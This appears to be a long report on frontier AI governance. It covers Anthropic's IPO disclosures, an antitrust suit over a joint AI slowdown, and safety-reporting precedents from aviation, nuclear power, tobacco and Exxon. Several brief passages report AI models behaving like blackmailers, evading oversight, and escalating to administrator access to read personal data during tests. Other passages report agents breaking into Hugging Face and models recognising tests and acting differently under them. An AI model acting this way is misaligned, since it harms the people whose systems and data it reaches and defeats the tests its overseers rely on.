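Google's founders gave *Playboy* an interview in April 2004, a week before the company filed to go public. The magazine published it in August, just before the share sale. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview violated securities law. The SEC can also make a company delay its offering until the publicity fades.

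If Serazio is right that talk of human extinction attracts investors, a lawyer could argue that even an essay on the subject conditions the market for a company's shares. Anthropic took this risk several times. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that days after its June notice, the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, 44 days before the public filing and so outside the 30 days before it, although the essay stayed on Amodei's website. Karpf accused Anthropic of boasting about a $30 trillion market for its products, and such talk would be much easier to attack as publicity for the shares. Trading began 24 days after the filing, so any objection from the SEC can't have delayed the offering for long.

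These rules cover the company and people acting on its behalf. Evan Hubinger gave his own opinion in his September post, but a lawyer for disappointed investors might try to attribute it to Anthropic. The easiest advice for lawyers to give is that all staff should say nothing, and a manager who already wants a critic to be quiet can pass that advice on without feeling guilty.

### What must investors hear?

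Senator Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite people to invest while warning them about extinction. Anthropic had little legal choice, because a prospectus must describe the material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 2% chance of an accident that destroys half its value. The expected loss is $10 billion, which investors would want to know about. By the same test, even a small chance of extinction is material.

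People who buy shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to make it accurate, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. Describing the risk bluntly could help people who sue the company after an accident, because it shows the company knew of the danger, but a milder description invites comparison with what its own staff say online.

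Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Many of the risk factors concern ordinary matters such as computing contracts. But Anthropic also told investors that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had become better at getting around oversight, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also disclosed the break-ins during its security tests, which involved four models. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

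Those incidents had to be described as facts, because a company whose models have already broken into someone's computers can't safely say only that this could happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for repeating its general warnings about privacy risks when, according to the investors, it already knew about a serious privacy bug.

The prospectus and the public statements agree on the subjects but differ in how strongly they put things:

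| Subject | Prospectus | Public statements by Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% |
| Loss of control | Models could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| Speed | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | "We must slow the pace," Amodei wrote |
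| AI that builds its successors | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, on Mowshowitz's reading | Amodei wanted companies to pursue it "very carefully, if at all" |

The quotations from the prospectus appear in Mills's article and in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nolan also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the worry exists "within our organization", which gives investors some warning about posts like Hubinger's.

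Mills called the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both judgements are reasonable, since Mills compared Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The last row of the table is the most troubling because, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on something its chief executive thinks may be too dangerous to do at all.

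A prospectus also covers only the risks to investors. If an accident cost Anthropic $5 billion in damages and cost hospitals another $200 billion that they could not recover from the company, the prospectus would have to cover only the $5 billion. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, therefore wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for everyone else.

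False reassurance is legally riskier than alarm under these laws. Telling investors that the company monitors every test, while knowing that it doesn't, can be fraud even if an executive says it on a podcast rather than in a prospectus, and even if the company isn't listed. Phrasing a claim as an opinion doesn't always protect the speaker. "We believe our models are safe" is false if he doesn't believe it, and can mislead if he leaves out test results that undermine it. Employees may report such statements to the SEC, as described earlier.

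Once a company is listed, American law gives it some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not for statements made in connection with its first offering. But commercial pressure may now discourage honest forecasts. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported critics' view that public ownership will test Anthropic's commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained. This gives it one defence against shareholders who would like fewer warnings.

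OpenAI was also preparing to list. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on the offering. Two days later Sam Altman welcomed Amodei's plan, and in October OpenAI defended its dismissal of the three safety researchers, so the preparations didn't stop the company from speaking publicly. They may help explain Altman's softer warnings about jobs, though he isn't known to have said so. OpenAI's drafts, with the lawyers' comments, would settle the question.

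### When can agreement be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts won't consider any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and that a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like one. Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that pauses alone, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

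A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But he also notes that a pause will hold only if the companies commit themselves, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheats, and that each of these is also evidence of an agreement.

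Rivals can break competition law without a written contract, since a court can infer an agreement from what they say and do. US airlines once talked publicly about "capacity discipline", which meant not adding too many seats. Passengers sued, claiming that the airlines had used these statements to coordinate, and two airlines settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can also act when a company invites a rival to collude and the rival doesn't respond. In 2006 it settled a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a conference call with investors to suggest how its only rival might help end a price war.

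### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July statement by AI company staff, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

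The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The companies have several good defences, the most obvious being that they never made an agreement. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment when competing labs "agree on something so critical", but sharing an opinion is different from making a commitment. Amodei committed only Anthropic, and only to embedded evaluators. He also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests that the companies had not already made a deal. Altman's promise to adopt evaluators too is closer to a commitment, but outside checks don't by themselves limit what anyone sells.

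The companies can also argue that they were lobbying. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that reduces competition. Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard when Amodei predicted in his essay that progress would "still seem fast".

Even a weak lawsuit can affect what people say. If a court decided that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month for 10 million people over a year, the damages would be $120 million, tripled by law to $360 million. The companies would also have to hand over internal messages about pacing. Eleven weeks after filing, a case like this would normally still be waiting for a judge to decide whether it can proceed.

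### Did they need a waiver?

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

They were probably both right, about different things. Each company can hire evaluators, publish its test results and tighten its own rules without anyone's permission. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Amodei's plan included an agreed limit on how fast everyone's models improve, which is much riskier legally.

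Washington was mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Some senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request a ruse.

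In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether joint slowdowns need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that "guidance would be welcome and useful". One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that the developers had already shown their incentives were wrong. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't identify who said what, so the balance of views may not represent antitrust experts in general.

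Guidance could come quite quickly. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a specific plan, and it and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A letter wouldn't stop customers from suing. A law requiring companies to slow down would solve more of the problem, because companies that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring with each other.

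### Which statements does each law discourage?

Competition law never requires a company to say anything about risk. Securities law requires a good deal, but only what matters to investors.

| Statement | Securities law | Competition law |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident has happened | Required in the prospectus if material | Allowed |
| AI may cause a catastrophe | Required in the prospectus if material; risky as publicity just before filing | Allowed |
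| Our models are safe | Can be fraud if false or misleading | Allowed |
| We will slow down whatever our rivals do | Required in the prospectus if material | Allowed |
| We will slow down if our rivals do | Required in the prospectus if material | Strongly discouraged |
| The government should slow us all down | Allowed, with care about timing | Protected as lobbying |

Amodei's essay of 30 November belongs mostly in the last row. He published it 11 days after trading began, while dealers still had to provide the prospectus. In September he had proposed that companies coordinate on limits. In the November essay he instead outlined legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds its successors, and described Anthropic's own steps as "voluntary and unilateral". An antitrust lawyer would have suggested the same changes, though he may have made them because he thought a law would work better.

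## How did aviation and nuclear power handle safety reports in confidence?

Aviation workers in the United States send NASA about 10,000 confidential safety reports a month. Every American utility with a nuclear plant lets inspectors, some from other utilities, grade it in private. Both industries became much safer while these systems ran, which makes them the strongest precedents for working on safety in private. But both also had public authorities that investigated accidents and could ground aircraft or shut down reactors. Even with those authorities in place, the confidential systems missed some serious dangers.

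### One report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

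The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next spring. It soon decided that another agency should receive the reports, because, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, people wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them. NASA had no such power, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

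Imagine that a pilot misreads a chart today and flies 500 feet below her assigned altitude for a minute. Nobody is hurt, and she could probably keep quiet and get away with it. If she reports it, this is what happens, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. She fills in a form. A strip at the top carries her name and address, and the rest describes what happened.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days.
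3. If they think the chart could mislead other pilots, they send an alert, without her name, to an organisation that can change it.
4. An analyst may telephone her for more detail. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy.
5. If the report is useful enough, the analysts remove anything else that might identify her and add it to a public database. NASA destroys the original.

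In 2023, for example, an alert described a holding pattern (the loop an aircraft flies while it waits) that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed differently. NASA could not have ordered a correction itself, but an FAA office confirmed the mistake and gave a date for correcting it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA may not use her report against her. It can still learn about the descent in another way, such as from a controller, and find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she made an honest mistake, sent the report within 10 days, and has had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. If she reports a crime or an accident, NASA passes the report to the authorities with her name still on it. The immunity also applies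 only to FAA penalties, so her airline could still discipline her if it found out.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Analysts can't study every report in depth. According to an older InvestigateWest article, staff fully processed only 20% of reports, and the system's director said funding had been flat since 1997. More analysts could probably find more hazards in the same reports.

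The number of reports can't show whether flying has become safer. Early on, NASA received about 400 a month, and the increase since then could come from more flights, more trust in the system or an easier form. The newsletter calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The evidence that the reports changed how people fly is better. They contributed to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and to training crews to question a captain's mistake.

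### What aviation makes public

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. It publishes what happened and why, names the airline and the manufacturer, and recommends changes, although it can't order them. Its investigation of the TWA crash uncovered the United crew's near miss. Aviation's confidential system therefore exists partly because a public investigation showed that private warnings had failed to prevent the crash.

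*Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, argues that the separation between airlines, regulators and investigators is essential because, without it, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself chose the outsiders who would investigate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. It could act on a reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes that reading was wrong.

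The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in September 2020, describes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. The company didn't tell pilots that MCAS existed. It also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic, and federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA or its customers.

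The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, who stay on the company's payroll while acting for the agency. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and his colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or failed to investigate them properly. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

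Republicans on the House committee called its 737 MAX report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If so, the rules allowed the regulator to approve an aircraft without knowing the worst test result for its most dangerous feature.

NASA's system didn't prevent the second crash either. In November 2018 an American captain reported to it that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The Dallas Morning News found the report in the public database the following March, after the crash in Ethiopia. Boeing had kept pilots from knowing much about MCAS, which limited what they could report.

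NASA withholds pilots' names from safety reports so that other people can learn what went wrong, whereas Boeing concealed the hazards themselves. A frontier AI company that cites aviation as a reason to keep a test result private is following Boeing's example rather than NASA's, unless it also sends the result to somebody who can act on it.

In December 2020 Congress extended aviation's whistleblower protections to employees of aircraft manufacturers and set penalties for managers who interfere with staff doing checks for the FAA. Retaliation complaints continued. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had told him to "shut up" about gaps in the body of the 787 airliner. Boeing disputed his engineering claims and said it prohibited retaliation.

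### Grades behind closed doors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government ones. Two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The utilities were acting in their own interest, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this situation. Officials told him that each utility had operated in isolation before the accident at Three Mile Island.

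The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling, drawing partly on Rees, and described its inspections. Every two years, about 20 people spent two weeks at each plant, after two weeks of preparation. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They watched people work, including how operators handled emergencies in a simulator, and wrote up their findings without a checklist.

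The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows its full report on a plant only to the utility that runs it. INPO posts any lessons useful to the rest of the industry on a private website, without naming the plant. But once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and shows them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner that evening INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

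Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurance company reads the grades at INPO's office and charges better plants lower premiums. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to prove that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance.

INPO also doesn't promote nuclear power in the media or to legislators, because this would undermine its credibility, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). An industry body that inspected AI companies would have to be equally careful about joining the argument over how dangerous AI is.

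The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does its own inspections and can shut down a plant. If INPO finds that a utility hasn't reported a defect as federal law requires, INPO must make sure it gets reported. INPO's confidentiality therefore doesn't cover the most serious defects.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how INPO's private pressure and the NRC's power to shut plants work together. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. For more than two years, INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant didn't improve enough, and the NRC ordered it shut in 1987. While it was shut, its owner proposed a plan for restarting, which a panel convened by INPO criticised so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

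### How much credit does INPO deserve?

The industry improved enormously. INPO's own figures compare a typical plant in the early 1980s with one in 2007:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its maximum possible output that a plant produced | 63% | Over 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' radiation dose and accident rate | – | Both about one seventh of the earlier level |

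It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because it covered every plant from the start, so there are no similar plants without it to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators gained decades of experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running, were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance.

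Some weak plants also closed. If eight plants ran at 70% of their maximum output and two ran at 35%, the average would be 63%, and closing the two would raise it to 70% without any plant improving. Closures can't explain an average above 91%, so most of the gain must have come from better operation. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such intrusive inspections probably had some effect, but nobody has measured it precisely.

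Secrecy makes INPO's effect on safety harder to judge. Outsiders hear about its failures when a plant gets into trouble, but they rarely hear about dangers it found in time. If INPO had prevented ten serious accidents, the public evidence might look much the same as if it had prevented one.

### Millstone and Davis-Besse

George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, found in 1992 that operators of its oldest reactor were moving all the fuel into a storage pool at once, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only a third. He spent about two years trying to get the company to deal with the problem, then went to the NRC, some of whose staff had known about the practice for years. Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut, and one never ran again. Before the owner could restart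 the other two, the NRC required it to let an independent group check how it treated employees who raised concerns.

In May 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a policy on raising concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC expects nuclear companies to make their workers feel free to take safety concerns to a manager or directly to the agency, and it holds companies responsible for how their contractors treat workers. The policy is not a regulation, but the law separately forbids retaliation. A nuclear engineer can take a concern to an agency whose inspectors understand reactors, while an AI engineer in California would probably have to rely on the attorney general.

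The NRC has had trouble following its own advice. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a science advocacy group that often criticises the industry, cited evidence that many NRC staff distrusted their managers. It joked that the NRC "may have the largest refrigerator in town", a reference to "chilled" workplaces, where staff are afraid to raise safety concerns.

The failure at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, came closer to an accident. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO regularly evaluated the plant. The NRC had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001 to check for cracks, but let the reactor run until February. In 2006 the operator agreed to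 pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

INPO was better at spreading the lessons of Davis-Besse than at detecting the corrosion there. It called the case a "defining moment" and sent every American nuclear plant a report on the failures of safety culture behind the corrosion. The report's recommendations included discussing the case with managers, and INPO teams checked that each plant had acted.

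At Millstone, someone gave a warning and managers resisted it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC depended on facts that the operator was misreporting. A confidential inspection can fail in both situations, because inspectors who visit for two weeks every two years rely heavily on what the plant's staff are willing to tell them.

### Would this work for AI companies?

Neither industry kept everything secret:

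| Information | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who made a mistake | Confidential, unless it involves an accident or crime | Known to the plant and INPO |
| What others can learn from it | Public | Shared with INPO's members, without the plant's name |
| How each company compares | NASA gives no grades | Shown to chief executives and the insurer |
| What caused a serious accident | Public | Public |

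Researchers have proposed versions of both systems for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, think voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could learn from INPO and from aviation. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests a group modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which industry and government study safety data together. The success of such a body would depend on conditions that helped aviation and nuclear power but that AI companies only partly meet.

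Nuclear executives put pressure on weak plants because an accident at one could hurt them all. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all of its reactors. AI companies have less reason to worry about each other. Anthropic sold its shares to the public four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic win customers, so a rival's accident might even bring it business. A disaster that killed thousands of people would probably give AI companies more reason to worry about each other, but the utilities founded INPO only after their own disaster.

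Even in nuclear power, not all newcomers feel this pressure. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A former NRC official said that newcomers are more likely to see it as red tape. Some are also protective of their designs. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place said that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with several reactor developers so that they can talk at all. Frontier AI companies compete more directly than the old utilities did, and rivals would most like to copy much of what an inspector would want to see, such as how a company trains its models.

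A law could give AI companies a shared financial stake in each other's safety before a disaster occurs. The blogger Reddy points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor operator must contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant. If six AI companies had the same arrangement, a $12 billion accident at one would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would want to know whether the others were monitoring their tests.

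Inspectors also need agreed standards. All the stations INPO oversees now report the same data, so INPO can compare them. AI companies don't agree on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared official and independent definitions and found that some include near misses while others require harm. It found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI. A definition that requires harm would have excluded the United crew's approach to Dulles, even though the crew's report of it was the one that could have saved the people on the TWA flight.

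The third condition is a regulator that can shut down an unsafe operation. The National Commission cited finance as a warning. In 2004 the SEC began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. No American agency inspects frontier AI companies the way the NRC inspects reactors. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but that would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in testing.

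That condition is now weakening in nuclear power as well. The NRC plans fewer plant inspections, partly on the argument that the industry's safety culture is strong. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' urgent demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety rules. If INPO worked largely because utilities feared the NRC, it could become less effective just as the NRC relies on it more.

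Some researchers would therefore require AI companies to report incidents rather than rely on voluntary reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that nuclear operators must tell the NRC about certain equipment failures even when nobody was in danger. In 2024, for example, Millstone's operator reported that a containment system had been out of service for eight hours. A duty to report can also coexist with protection for the person who made the mistake. The EU's aviation rules cover both mandatory and voluntary reports, require names to be removed, and promise not to punish honest errors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for serious incidents under the AI Act.

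AI companies have plenty of small failures to learn from, and OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for more. That public report passed on a warning of the kind that TWA's pilots never received. But small failures help only if they resemble the large ones. The next crew to approach Dulles faced the same mountain, while the next AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, and there may be no harmless early version of a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus. Models can also recognise a test, as Jacob Coxon warned, so a model might behave well in tests and badly in real use.

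A confidential channel like NASA's would be the easiest part to copy. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by ARI, a policy group that wants stronger AI rules, proposes a voluntary federal hub that would let contributors share their names only with its staff. According to the paper, existing AI incident databases lack legal guarantees of confidentiality and mostly collect cases the media have already covered. With such guarantees, a researcher who can't legally share her doubts with an outside evaluator could report them to the hub instead.

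But removing her name would protect her less than it protects a pilot, because far fewer people see an AI company's test result than use a flight chart. The hub could protect her better by waiting to publish the lesson until several companies had reported the same problem, but this would delay the warning to everyone else. If the danger were urgent, the hub would have to choose between protecting her and warning others quickly, so it would need a way to tell a regulator immediately without naming her.

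## What happened when industries kept known dangers to themselves?

Aviation and nuclear power could keep some safety reports confidential because the reports reached somebody who could act on them. Other organisations also knew about dangers that the public didn't, but handled them badly. Cigarette makers and Exxon publicly contradicted their own experts. In the space shuttle programme, a warning never reached the people who decided on the launch. The chemical industry promised to improve but had no penalty for companies that didn't.

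### Contradicting your own experts

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at a New York hotel. They wanted a response to research that linked smoking to lung cancer, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *TIRC Announced*, a summary based on court papers, reports that the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million people.

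In the advertisement, the companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. They also promised a research committee under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity", with advisers who had no interest in the cigarette business. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices.

By 1954 tobacco companies had internal evidence that smoking was dangerous, although they could still argue that the proof was incomplete. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the research in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe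 nicotine was addictive.

The lawyer's memo was leaked. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages. In 1994 about 4,000 of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, whose university put them online after the company failed to recover them in court. State lawsuits then forced the industry to release millions more. Williams broke his duty of confidentiality, and the public probably would not have seen those pages in 1994 if he had kept it.

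The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that for more than 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. The government failed to prove one of its accusations, that the companies had deliberately kept less dangerous cigarettes off the market. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling and held that the right to free speech doesn't protect deliberately false or misleading statements, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections, but according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals delayed these until 2017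 and 2018, more than 60 years after the "Frank Statement".

Nobody knows how many deaths the tobacco companies' denials caused. The US surgeon general estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 20 million Americans in the previous 50 years, but many of them would have smoked whatever the companies said. If the denials caused only 1% of those deaths, that is 200,000 people.

Exxon's scientists began warning executives about global warming in 1977, and journalists uncovered the internal documents in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.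 The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it matched the temperatures that followed, within the margin of error.

Ten of the 16 projections passed this test, or 63%. Some documents contained several versions of one projection, for higher and lower emissions. If those versions are counted as a single projection, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government scientists.

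Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than predicting no warming. For example, if the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, the model would score about 75%. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

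Exxon's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models weren't good enough. Yet a 1982 briefing circulated widely among Exxon's managers had implied a difference of 1.3°C.

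ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge praised the company's staff and rejected a claim that it had defrauded investors. But that case was about how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, so it doesn't settle whether its executives misled the public about the science. Two of the study's three authors had given expert help to people suing oil companies, which is a reason to check their work carefully. Anyone can do so, because the documents and temperature records are public.

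Exxon didn't hide all of its research. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published scientific papers, and academic scientists had reached the same conclusions independently, so the public lost little information through Exxon's silence. The damage came from the doubt that its executives spread, though nobody has measured how much that delayed climate policy.

The Exxon case also complicates the distinction between facts and forecasts. If a company's forecasters consistently expect serious harm and its chief executive says nobody can forecast such harm, the executive misleads people about what the company believes, even though the harm hasn't happened yet.

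### A warning that stopped too low

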